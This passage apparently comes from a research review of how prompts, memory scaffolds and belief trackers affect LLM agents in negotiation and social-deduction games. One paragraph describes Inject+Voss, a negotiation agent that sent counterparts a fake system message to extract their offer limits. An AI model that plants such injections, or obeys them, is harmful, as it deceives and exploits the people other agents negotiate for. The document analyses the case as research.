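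GPT-4o-mini doesn't reason at length before answering unless a prompt tells it to, so NegoMate's prompt supplied reasoning that the model would otherwise have skipped. A reasoning model does much of this preparation unprompted and might gain less from the same instructions. The therapist prompt supplied something even more basic by reminding the agent that buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones. GPT-4o-mini seems to have needed the reminder. In one negotiation, a buyer who had been offered the chair for $100 mentioned the shop's price of $120 and asked for a price closer to that. In another, the buyer agreed to pay $126 with a cushion included.

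### Why one model can't reveal the model's share

The competition can't show how much of an agent's success came from GPT-4o-mini, because every agent used it. The model effect in the formula from the previous section is the same in every score, so it becomes part of the overall mean. The interaction can't be separated from the prompt's effect either, so we can't tell whether NegoMate's prompt is good in general or only good for GPT-4o-mini. Because only the prompts varied, they explain all the differences between agents apart from luck.

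The researchers also set up the contest in ways that strengthened the prompts' influence. They chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed complicated instructions closely, and they reduced the randomness in its answers. They opened every system prompt with "Pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation", which made the agents follow the entrants' advice much more reliably in pilot tests. This suited a contest between prompts, but it meant telling the model to ignore its own knowledge of negotiation, which is a large part of what a better model would contribute.

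The $39 gap between the best and worst prompts in the chair negotiation doesn't contradict Project Deal, where a better model was worth a few dollars and aggressive instructions had no clear effect. The chair competition compared the extremes among 197 prompts, at least one of which was deliberately bad. Project Deal compared two models and one broad feature of the instructions, in a market where most goods were cheap. Only a factorial experiment can compare the effects of the model and the instructions directly.

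### Decrypto: 625 prompts and two models

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with a word game. An encoder and a decoder share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, the encoder receives a code of three different digits and gives a hint for each one. The decoder and an opposing interceptor then both guess the code. The interceptor doesn't know the keywords but sees all the earlier hints and codes. If the third keyword is "thunder", "lightning" is a safe hint for the decoder. But once the interceptor has seen both "lightning" and "Zeus" paired with 3, any other hint about storms will give that digit away. The team loses after two wrong guesses by the decoder or two correct ones by the interceptor, and wins if it survives eight turns.

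To give good hints, the encoder must keep track of what two other players know, so the game mainly tests social reading. The researchers wrote five system prompts and five turn-by-turn prompts each for the encoder and the decoder, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. They tested the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, running 96 games per combination, or 60,000 games for each model.

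In Decrypto, the prompts had little effect on how many turns a team survived, and model size was the best predictor. Lupu and colleagues conclude that language models' poor play is more likely to come from weak reasoning than from badly tuned prompts.

This is better evidence than either negotiation study on the relative importance of model and prompt, because the researchers assigned both. However, all the prompts covered the rules, the player's role and the task for that turn, so the experiment mostly tested phrasing. A prompt that requires extra work can matter more, as the Werewolf prompts did for some small models. The two Llama models also differ almost ninefold in size, and wording might matter more when comparing models of similar ability.

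Lupu and colleagues also suggest that the purpose of a test should decide whether the prompt counts as part of the game or part of the agent. When the purpose is to compare general-purpose models, they treat the prompt as part of the game, like the board, and don't allow anyone to tune it. They recommend testing with a range of prompts so that no single wording favours one model. When the purpose is to build the best Decrypto player, they treat the prompt as part of the agent, and tuning it is the designer's job. The system prompts in Project Deal and the MIT competition mixed the two, since they both described the situation and passed on a person's tactics.

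### Advice and information

Together, these studies suggest that broad tactical advice matters less than information the model lacks, at least for strong models. Pretraining exposes a model to a great deal of writing about negotiation, so an instruction to bargain hard adds little. But training can't supply private facts about the model's owner, such as what is already in their garage. This is an inference from several different experiments, none of which randomly assigned both advice and information to a range of models.

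In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well from a short interview. Tougher or friendlier bargaining might have changed the price, but to avoid the duplicate, the agent needed to know what he already owned.

Inject+Voss, an entry in the MIT competition, shows how valuable a missing fact can be. It used prompt injection, which means inserting text that another model mistakes for legitimate instructions. It sent its counterparts what looked like a system message, asking them to list three offers, from their opening bid to their best and final one, and assuring them that the answers would stay hidden. When a counterpart later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation author Chris Voss. The question is ordinary tactical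 advice, but the agent could time it well because it knew how far the other side would go. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, though its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12% for the impression it left.

How a prompt describes the situation can also determine whether a model can do the task at all. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy and colleagues (2025) used data from test games to repeatedly revise their description of the Diplomacy board, until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish full games with negotiation. The model needed no extra training, whereas earlier systems had relied on frontier models or on training for the game. Larger models still played best. Finishing a game is much easier than playing it well, but a model that can't follow the board will score badly however persuasive it is.

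A model won't necessarily use a fact it is given. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. *LLM Rationalis?* tested models with and without detailed market information and found that they stuck to extreme positions regardless of context.

Decrypto provides the clearest case of a failure that a change in instructions did not fix. Lupu and colleagues asked models playing the encoder to predict what the interceptor would guess. Most of the models, including the reasoning models o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicted a correct guess on nearly every turn, when the real rate was about 52%. They did this even on the first turn, when the interceptor has no earlier hints and can only guess at random. An emphasized reminder that the interceptor does not know the keywords did not improve the predictions. These models are from 2024 and early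 2025, and newer ones may do better. But when a model is told the relevant fact and still reasons as if it were false, the failure is much more likely to lie in the model than in the wording of its instructions.

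## Memory: what the scaffold stores and gives back

A system prompt usually stays the same throughout a game, but what an agent needs to know about the other players changes every turn. The scaffold therefore has to store past events and put some of them into each new prompt. It can also infer things from those events, such as what other players know. Making such inferences is part of social reading, so a memory component can end up doing part of what the test is meant to measure.

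### Five kinds of memory

The simplest memory is the full transcript, which the scaffold sends again on every call. It loses nothing but grows with every turn. A typical game of Hanabi lasts at least 60 turns, but Ramesh and colleagues found the full transcript impractical for games of more than 30, because the text outgrew the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A transcript can also change how an agent behaves. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026), agents that could see earlier rounds of a discussion repeated themselves more. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that a longer history can erode cooperation in social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted to let the others down. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) reports that the effect depends on how the model interprets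 the history.

Summaries are shorter, but the agent can't recover anything they leave out. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026), which offers summaries as one form of memory for simulated discussions, notes that early details disappear and that the agent's own stance shapes what remains. A villager in Werewolf who already suspects someone might keep the evidence against that player and drop the evidence in their favour. *LeanMem* (2026) stores different kinds of information in different forms, and replacing them all with summaries reduced accuracy more than any other change its developers tried.

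With retrieval, the scaffold stores everything and searches for the records that seem relevant. The agent doesn't see whatever the search misses. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) tested an agent that plays a character in long conversations and has a component that decides what to recall. Without that component, the agent still received 16 records from an ordinary similarity search, but one of its scores fell by 29 points and another fell by 16 points.

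The model can also write notes for itself. These can include interpretations, such as a suspicion that one player is protecting another, but the model reads any mistakes in them as facts on the next turn.

Finally, the game engine can keep the record. It doesn't make mistakes of this kind, but it stores only what the programmer chose to include. For example, a list of what Hanabi players know about their cards may omit who gave each hint and when, which a player needs to know to work out what a partner meant.

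Memory has a large effect on scores in tests of recall. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.628 on questions about long conversations with its memory and 0.417 without it. It did about as well with only one of its two layers of memory as with both. In *RecMem* (2026), removing the raw record of conversations lowered the score from 81.1 to 51.9, while removing one of the layers distilled from that record lowered it by about one point. These results show that an agent needs access to conversations to answer questions about them, but not that memory makes it better at cooperating, persuading or detecting lies.

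### Generative Agents: memory and believable behaviour

The best-known retrieval design comes from Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who ran 25 characters in a simulated village on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scaffold added everything a character observed to a list called the memory stream. Before each decision, it gave every memory a score:

*score* = recency + importance + relevance

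Recency started at 1 and shrank by 0.5% for every game hour since the agent had last used the memory. The model rated each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the memory was created, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance was the similarity in meaning between the memory and the current situation, which the scaffold calculated from numerical representations of the two texts. The scaffold then rescaled each part of the score to between 0 and 1 and put as many of the top-scoring memories into the prompt as would fit.

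Rescaling increases the effect of recency, which otherwise decays slowly. A memory that the agent hasn't used for 48 hours still has a raw recency of 0.79. But if it is the least recently used memory on the list, rescaling turns that into 0, while the most recently used memory gets 1. The first memory then needs one more point from importance and relevance combined to match the other's total score.

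The stream also held reflections and plans. Reflections were general conclusions that the scaffold had the model draw from a character's memories whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150. Without reflections, a character called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he ran into most often, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. Plans kept characters consistent over the day. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one.

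For the ablation, 100 people each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five sets of interview answers by how believable they were. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players:

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
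| Human crowdworkers playing the character | 22.95 |
| Agent without reflections, plans or observations | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. The paper reports a gap of eight standard deviations between the first and last agents, but these measure uncertainty about the ratings, which shrinks as more people vote, so they don't show how much better the answers were. If the researchers used TrueSkill's default settings, the ratings imply that the full agent would win about 93% of comparisons with the agent that had no memory and about 69% with the agent that lacked only reflections.

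The study measured how believably characters behaved, which is different from social skill because a believable character could still lose every negotiation. Characters also couldn't answer some questions, such as who was running for mayor, without memory. Even the full agent made mistakes. One character, Tom, remembered that he planned to discuss the election at a Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure that there was a party, because the search had found the memory of his plan and missed the memory of the party.

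*Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, by Thudium, Cimini and colleagues, tested a similar scaffold in a game with measurable success. Eight GPT-4 agents voted one another out, as in the television show *Survivor*. All eight had a memory stream and reflections. Some also kept written impressions of their rivals, set themselves goals, or did both. Over 23 games, these additions made no significant difference to how long an agent survived (*p* = 0.48). Because every agent had the basic memory, the experiment can't show how much that memory helped. In a separate set of 17 games, agents with a charismatic persona won 82% of the time against agents with an aloof one, so the game could detect at least one large effect of the scaffold.

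### Three scaffolds for Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues provide much better evidence on memory and social success. They had each of 17 models play Hanabi in teams of two to five copies of itself, with ten fixed deals for each team size. Every model played with two scaffolds, Watson and Sherlock, and four of the strongest also played with a third, Mycroft.

Watson, the simple scaffold from o4-mini's turn described earlier, shows only what each player has learned directly from hints. The researchers included the other players' knowledge because models otherwise gave hints that their partners didn't need.

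Sherlock adds a list, compiled from the game engine, of what each card could still be from its owner's point of view. Suppose a player holds a yellow 5 and a red 1, and a partner points out the red card. Watson records that the second card is red, and Sherlock adds that the first is not. The list reflects only hints, so the model still has to account for the discards itself. Sherlock also includes general strategy advice and an instruction to estimate probabilities before choosing a move.

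Mycroft removes the engine's deductions and its record of what the other players know. Instead, the model receives its output from the previous turn, including the reasons for its move and its notes on what each player can tell about their cards. It must update these notes every turn. The engine still reports direct hints about the model's own cards.

Even with Watson, the reasoning models generally scored above 13 points and the non-reasoning models below 10. Sherlock raised the scores of most reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gained 2.7 points on average, but o4-mini gained only 0.6. Sherlock lowered the scores of all the non-reasoning models except Mistral Medium 3. The GPT-4.1 models lost 2.4 points on average, Grok-3 lost 3.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1.

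This is a large interaction between model and scaffold, and a test on any one model would have missed it.

Most of the non-reasoning models played far fewer turns with Sherlock, which suggests that they lost their three lives sooner. Ramesh and colleagues observed that these models coped with simple rules, such as always making the safe play, but often became confused when they had to calculate probabilities. GPT-4.1 sometimes rated the possible moves badly before writing any reasoning, then reasoned from those ratings. The researchers expect that asking for the reasoning first would probably restore scores to the Watson level. If they are right, part of the loss comes from the answer format, not from memory. They think Mistral Medium 3 benefited because it had little prior knowledge of Hanabi.

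### Were the deductions what helped?

Sherlock changes several things at once, so its overall effect can't show what the deductions were worth. Ramesh and colleagues looked into this with Grok-3-mini, playing one five-player deal ten times with each prompt. Two of these scores, for Watson and the SPIN-Bench prompt, appeared earlier:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watson | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench, which also lists deductions | 14.5 |
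| SPIN-Bench without deductions | 15.4 |
| SPIN-Bench without deductions or the discard pile | 14.2 |
| Sherlock | 16.1 |

Removing the deductions from the SPIN-Bench prompt raised the score by 0.9 points, so Grok-3-mini was apparently not making good use of them. Sherlock restored the deductions, but it also added an instruction to calculate with them, a count of each card in the deck and a warning before the final round. Any of these additions could explain its higher score. The differences are also small for ten runs of one deal. The experiment gives no reason to think that a list of deductions by itself helps this model.

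### The model's own notes

Replacing the engine's deductions with the model's notes lowered the scores of all four models that tried Mycroft. o3 lost only about 1.2 points. The other three can also be compared with Watson, by adding the two changes together:

| Model | From Watson to Sherlock | From Sherlock to Mycroft | From Watson to Mycroft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | +2.5 | −2.1 | +0.4 |
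| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.9 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| o4-mini | +0.6 | −3.7 | −3.1 |

o4-mini scored about three points lower with Mycroft, which has it keep its own notes, than with the simple scaffold Watson, which doesn't list deductions or require notes. Part of the reason may be that Watson's prompts include the hints the model's partners have received, while with Mycroft the model has to track those hints itself.

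The notes were poor. Ramesh and colleagues had a language model rate their overall quality in five-player games by comparing them with the engine's correct deductions. Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 and o4-mini's scored 0.25. The judge was also o4-mini, which is not ideal because it does this task badly, although it had the correct answers to check against. Grok-3-mini also scored higher in the Mycroft games, 14.9 against 11.3. This fits the idea that bad notes lead to bad play, but two models are too few to confirm it. These models date from 2025, and current ones may keep better notes.

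The researchers also had Grok-3-mini propose five moves each turn and choose among them. This added about 1.5 points with Watson in games of three or more players, but almost nothing with Sherlock. Another scaffold split the work among specialist agents, including a history agent that read past moves and guessed what teammates intended. With Watson, the history agent produced generic remarks that the deciding agent ignored. With Sherlock, examples in the prompt encouraged it to speculate, and two-player scores became so erratic (one game reached 23 while a few ended below 10) that the researchers removed it from two-player games.

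### What is left to test

Sherlock does part of the social reading for the model by using the hints to rule out cards and showing what each player knows. The model still has to work out why a partner chose a particular hint. A Sherlock score therefore measures how well a model cooperates when software does some of the deducing, and overstates how well the model would do alone.

Sherlock is still the right test for a developer who plans to ship an agent with such a list. But no engine can list what everybody knows in a negotiation or an argument, so Mycroft is the closer match for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can keep track of other people's knowledge in an ordinary conversation.

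Mycroft's drawback is that it also tests bookkeeping. For example, cards change position after a play or a discard, and a model that loses track of them will write wrong notes even if it understands its partners well. An evaluator could separate the two skills by adding a fourth scaffold that supplies a complete log of hints and moves but no deductions. If the rest of the prompt stayed the same, comparing the new scaffold with Sherlock would show how well the model deduces. A comparison with Mycroft would show how much worse the model does when it has to keep its own record. The log would also give the order of events, which neither Watson nor Sherlock provides.

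### Training a small model to play

Ramesh and colleagues also changed the model while keeping the scaffolds fixed. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small non-reasoning model that averaged 4.8 points with Sherlock and 1.7 with Mycroft. Training it to imitate games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its Sherlock score by about 21%. Reinforcement learning, starting again from the original model, raised the scores much more, to 12.3 with Sherlock and 8.3 with Mycroft, both about three points below o4-mini. This training used about 6,000 of o3's turns, with a language model's rating of every possible move. The researchers tested the trained model on deals that were not in its training data.

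With Sherlock, the trained model beat GPT-4.1, the best of the non-reasoning models, by 4.2 points. This comparison favors the trained model, because its training used Sherlock prompts, while GPT-4.1 does worse with Sherlock than with Watson. But the trained model also improved at a different game, so the gain isn't just a better fit to one prompt. In that game, ten copies of a model must propose numbers that add up to a hidden target, and they learn only whether their total is too high or too low. The trained model won 73% of these games and the original won 61%, and a repeat gave almost the same result.

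The model still scored higher after training when the engine did the deducing. The gap between Sherlock and Mycroft was 3.1 points before training and 4.0 afterwards. In relative terms, the trained model relied less on the engine, since its Mycroft score was two thirds of its Sherlock score, up from about one third. A smaller token budget can't explain the lower Mycroft score, because the trained model read twice as much text per turn with Mycroft and wrote about 30% more.

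### Memory in games of deception

Unlike in Hanabi, where every hint is true, an agent's memory in a hidden-role game also stores other players' lies. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, tested Llama 3.3 70B in five-player Secret Hitler. Three liberals play against a fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round, the players elect a president and a chancellor, who choose a policy from randomly drawn cards. The liberals win by passing five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The fascists win by passing six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three fascist policies have passed.

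Bauer's memory component stored the model's earlier reflections and choices and showed them to the model before each decision. Memory raised the overall win rate from 55.8% to 56.5%. With 100 games for each version, the standard error of that difference would be about seven points, so the experiment was too small to show whether memory helped or hurt slightly. When the model played as a liberal, memory lowered its accuracy at naming the other players' roles from 43.1% to 38.8%, compared with 37.5% for random guessing. Combining memory with an instruction to reason step by step gave the best win rate for liberals, 50.7%, but reduced the fascist win rate by almost 20 points.

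These results don't show that memory is useless in Secret Hitler, because the version without the component still received the current state of the game and a window of recent messages. Bauer was testing whether notes add anything to a partial transcript. The four opponents were also simple programs that chose their moves from a running reputation score for each player. A language model wrote their messages, but the messages didn't determine their moves, so remembering what they said is probably less useful than remembering what people said.

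An agent can also carry memories from one game to the next. In *WereWolf-Plus*, Xia, Song and colleagues (2025) stored a summary before each vote in Werewolf and later retrieved similar situations, favouring those from games the player had won. They tested this with Doubao, a ByteDance model, on the village side. Against werewolves played by DeepSeek-V3, its precision in identifying roles rose from 0.46 to 0.48. Against GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 0.89 to 0.66. Each figure comes from only ten games, so both changes could be luck. The method also has a weakness, because it judges each vote by the result of the game. If a villager votes out an innocent player and the village still wins, the scaffold will later offer that vote as a good example.

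Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play Avalon repeatedly. After each game, the software revealed everyone's role, and each agent assessed its own play in writing and commented on every other player. In later games, each agent saw its last three self-assessments and all its comments on the others. Five agents played 50 games in a row and developed reputations. The two players the others praised most in the first 20 games got 46% more places on quest teams in the last 30 than the two they praised least.

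All five players ran on the same model, and the software dealt the roles at random. A player's past record was therefore no evidence of which side they were on in the next game, and trusting someone because of it was a mistake. At least one agent noticed this and warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". How much of the 46% came from memory is also uncertain, because Ellawela doesn't report the same comparison for agents without memory, and the two favourites may have drawn good roles more often in the later games.

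Memory could still help by teaching agents how evil players tend to behave. Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, in groups of five to ten. The evil side won 48 games without memory and 40 with it, which is consistent with memory mostly helping the good players, who start with less information. But if memory made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and games that share memories are not independent.

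## Belief trackers and planners outside the model

The Hanabi engine could rely on every hint, but players in Avalon and Werewolf lie. A scaffold that takes over some of the model's social reasoning in these games needs a belief tracker, which is code that keeps a running estimate of each player's hidden role. A planner uses such estimates to choose what the agent does or says next. In some designs, the language model only reads the chat and writes the messages, while other code makes the decisions.

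### One update, step by step

A belief tracker takes in claims, votes and results, uses the rules to exclude impossible role assignments, and adjusts the probabilities of those that remain. The model then turns these probabilities into speech.

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle that shows why the second step matters. Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve are playing Avalon, and two of them are evil. Alice and Bob went on one quest, Carol and Dave went on another, and both quests failed. An evil player on a quest makes it fail 70% of the time. How likely is each player to be evil?

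There are ten possible pairs of evil players. Each failed team must contain an evil player, which rules out the four pairs that include Eve, as well as Alice with Bob and Carol with Dave. That leaves the four pairs that combine Alice or Bob with Carol or Dave. Each would produce two failures with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so they are equally likely. Eve must therefore be good, and everyone else has a 50% chance of being evil. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek R1 failed to work out that Eve was good, though larger models solved the puzzle.

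Now suppose that Alice votes against the next team, and that in past games evil players voted against such teams 60% of the time and good players 30% of the time (invented figures). Bayes' rule gives the new probability that Alice is evil:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

Exactly one of Alice and Bob is evil, so Bob's probability falls to 0.33. Carol and Dave stay at 0.5. The scaffold puts these numbers in the prompt, and the model might write a message arguing that Bob should go on the next quest instead of Alice. The arithmetic is easy, but finding good values for the 60% and the 30% is hard, and designers of belief trackers do this in different ways.

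### GRAIL in Avalon

Rahimirad and colleagues built GRAIL, an agent that plays the good side in six-player Avalon without Merlin. A small neural network uses the teams, votes and quest results to estimate how likely each player is to be evil. They trained it on records of more than 100,000 games, without any chat. A factor graph, which links variables to the constraints between them, then combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are evil and searches for the most likely complete set of roles.

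The language model reads the chat and answers, for each player, whether suspicion should increase, decrease or stay the same. GRAIL converts the answer into a starting probability of 0.5 plus or minus a small number, β, so with a β of 0.1 "increase" becomes 0.6. The model also writes the agent's messages, but it doesn't pick teams or vote. After the first quest, a fixed rule approves a team only if every member seems more likely to be good than evil.

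The researchers played 20 games for each pairing of a good team with an evil team. GRAIL ran on GPT-4.1, and so did ReCon, an earlier scaffold that prompts the model several times per turn. R1 and o4-mini played with a simpler scaffold and chose their own moves. These are the good side's win rates:

| Good side | Against random play | Against ReCon | Against R1 | Against o4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
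| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 71% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 38% |

The comparison with ReCon is more informative because both agents use the same model. GRAIL won 60 of 80 games and ReCon won 34, a gap far too large to be due to chance. GRAIL won only three more games in 80 than R1, which is no evidence that it plays better. But GRAIL's model generated far fewer tokens, about 4,000 per game compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents.

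For the ablations, Rahimirad and colleagues switched to Llama 3.1 models and played 40 games with each version. The agent with the smallest model (8 billion parameters) still won 75% of its games without the model's opinions about the chat. Without the factor graph, results depended heavily on model size, falling sharply for the smaller models. The full agent did best at every size. However, the version without the graph is a harsh test of the model because its belief about a player could take only three values: 0.5, 0.5 + β or 0.5 − β.

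GRAIL also played 15 games against people. In each, three GRAIL agents and one human formed the good team against two human evil players, who didn't know that any AI was involved. The good team won ten of these games, compared with four of 15 matching games in which o4-mini agents replaced GRAIL. The difference fell just short of the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.054). The researchers used o4-mini because R1's service was too slow and unreliable, so GRAIL was compared with a much weaker agent here than in the games between agents. The evil players rated the helpfulness of GRAIL's comments at 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for the human on the good team and 2.95 for o4-mini.

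GRAIL found people harder to read than agents. Its beliefs remained less certain in games with people, and the model's reading of the chat affected those beliefs more. A tracker that relies mainly on votes and quest results may therefore look better in games between agents than it would in games between people.

### The solver alone, the model alone, and both

In *CSP4SDG*, Xu, Meng and colleagues tested the parts separately. They replayed records of human games instead of having agents play, and asked each method to name every player's exact role after each round.

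Their tracker is a constraint solver that needs no training. It first discards every assignment of roles that contradicts a known fact, such as a quest with two fail cards and fewer than two evil members. It then scores each remaining assignment *a*:

*S*(*a*) = (product of the weights of the claims that *a* makes true) × (1 + sum of the weights of the hunches that *a* makes true)

A claim such as "I am Percival" (Percival is a good role) carries a very large weight, while hunches carry small weights. In the hand-set version, a player's vote for a team adds 0.1 to the score of a role assignment that makes the team's members good, and proposing the team adds 0.5. Dividing an assignment's score by the total for all assignments gives its probability. The solver gives an evil player's claim the same weight as a good player's, which is a strange choice for a game that involves lying, although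 evil players' claims often conflict with true ones.

The table shows the average probability that each method assigned to players' true roles, in games where the good players didn't lie about their roles. The model is GPT-4o-mini, given the full chat history.

| Game and point of view | Solver | Model | Model given the solver's answer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, outside observer | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
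| Avalon, loyal servant | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Avalon, Merlin | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Mafia, outside observer | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Mafia, mafia member | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The solver beats the model in every case, and adding the model to the solver makes the results worse. The label "solver" is slightly misleading, because a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) first converted the chat into claims and hunches. The comparison is therefore between a model that reads the chat and leaves the reasoning to code, and a model that does both itself.

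But the model's scores are too low to be a fair measure of its reasoning. An outside observer who ignored the game and gave each of Avalon's five roles the same probability would score 0.20, while the model scored 0.14. The last row covers a mafia member, who knows who the other mafia members are and therefore knows everyone's role before the game begins. Yet the model gave the right answers a probability of only 0.59, which rose to 0.89 when its prompt contained the solver's perfect answer. In these cases the model failed to use or report information it already had, and a better prompt might fix some of these failures.

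Xu and colleagues also tested five models in the same role: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. As outside observers of Avalon, the models scored 0.14 to 0.16 alone and 0.19 when given the solver's answer. The researchers conclude that the obstacle is "a conceptual limitation" rather than a lack of capacity, and that constraint-based reasoning will probably remain essential as models improve.

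That goes well beyond the evidence. All five are chat models of one generation, and a test on which they all score below chance is poor at detecting differences between them. The reasoning model R1, without any solver, played Avalon about as well as GRAIL.

### Choosing what to say by looking ahead

*MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) added a planner that chooses what to say. Its agent plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf with one night, one discussion and one vote. Each game has five players, one of whom is the werewolf.

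A language model first reduces each statement to simple actions, such as "player 2 suspects player 4". A small network with 25 million parameters then predicts how strongly each player suspects every other player, including the agent. The planner searches for a statement that minimizes total suspicion of the agent. A statement can combine up to three actions with one of eight facial expressions and one of eight tones of voice, for about 2.8 million possibilities.

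The planner can't try them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It builds a statement one choice at a time, each time taking the branch with the highest value of

average reward + 1.414 × √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

The first term favours branches that have worked well, and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches an untried branch, it completes the statement at random, has the network predict the resulting suspicion, and uses that prediction to update the averages along the path. After 500 rounds, the planner picks the statement with the lowest predicted suspicion, and the language model puts it into words. The planner looks only a short way ahead because it doesn't simulate how the other players will reply.

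In 400 games with a random mix of five scaffolds around Gemini 2.0 Flash, MultiMind won 49.8% of the time. A plain agent that reasons and then acts won 37.8%, and the best of the other three won 42.3%. The researchers then varied the planner and the belief model, playing 100 games against the plain agent with each version:

| Belief model | Planning method | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | Tree search, 1,000 rounds | 67% |
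| Small network | Tree search, 500 rounds | 66% |
| Small network | Breadth-first search, 500 tries | 61% |
| Small network | Random tries, 500 | 57% |
| Small network | Tree search, 200 rounds | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tree search, 200 rounds | 53% |

The nine-point lead of tree search over random tries could easily be chance, since its standard error is about seven points. The last two rows are more useful for dividing credit between model and scaffold. With 200 rounds each, Gemini predicted suspicion about as well as the specially trained network, but planning took more than ten minutes with Gemini and 4.4 seconds with the network. Here the scaffold seems to have supplied a faster way to use a skill the model already had.

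Eight volunteers also played ten games each, with four agents per game. MultiMind won 42.2% of its games, the human players 40.0% and the plain agent 26.2%. With so few games, the gap between MultiMind and the volunteers is too small to show that either played better, and the volunteers were not necessarily good at the game.

### Cicero: winning without persuading

The best-known social agent with a planner outside the language model is Cicero, which Meta's researchers built to play Diplomacy in 2022. A strategy engine chose a set of moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Many people took this as proof that an AI had learned to negotiate.

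Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested that interpretation in two ways. First, they ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other. Three copies could send messages, which, depending on the game, were normal, only about moves, or drawn at random from old games. The best kind of communication gained 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. So among copies of Cicero, sensible messages made little or no difference to the score.

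They also ran 24 games with human players, who knew that a computer was taking part. Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Its average results were also better than the humans' with each of the seven powers. As Austria, for example, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for humans.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had players enter their planned moves before each round of talks. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient hadn't planned the move and then made it. Cicero and the humans tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. Cicero's attempts succeeded with humans 10.9% of the time, while humans succeeded with one another 21.1% of the time.

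Cicero's weak influence may have been partly due to players recognizing it. By the end of a game, they could usually tell which powers Cicero was playing, and they may have discounted its suggestions because it was a computer. They thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from humans, although Cicero broke its promises less often than people did, according to the researchers' automatic detector. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who used Cicero's wins to measure its social influence would have greatly overestimated that influence.

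### Revac and the MindGames contest

Revac is a more recent agent with a simpler tracker. It won the open division of the social deduction track in MindGames, a NeurIPS 2025 contest with 944 agents from 76 teams. The agents played Secret Mafia, a six-player game similar to Werewolf. Revac's rating was 13.9, well ahead of the next agent's 7.8.

*Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes three versions of an agent. The first used one call to the model to review the evidence and another to choose an action. The second added profiles of the other players and a graph of who had accused, defended or voted against whom. If two players kept defending each other, for example, the graph would mark them as possible partners. The final version, Revac_8, added a step that picks a tone for each message, such as aggressive, withdrawn or sceptical.

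The developers call this last addition "arguably [the] most critical innovation", but no controlled ablation in real matches supports that, or shows what the memory or graph was worth. They did compare the versions on 13 prepared game situations. Half the score was for identifying roles and half for the quality of the reasoning, as rated by a language model:

| Underlying model | First version | With memory and graph | With tone selection |
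|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

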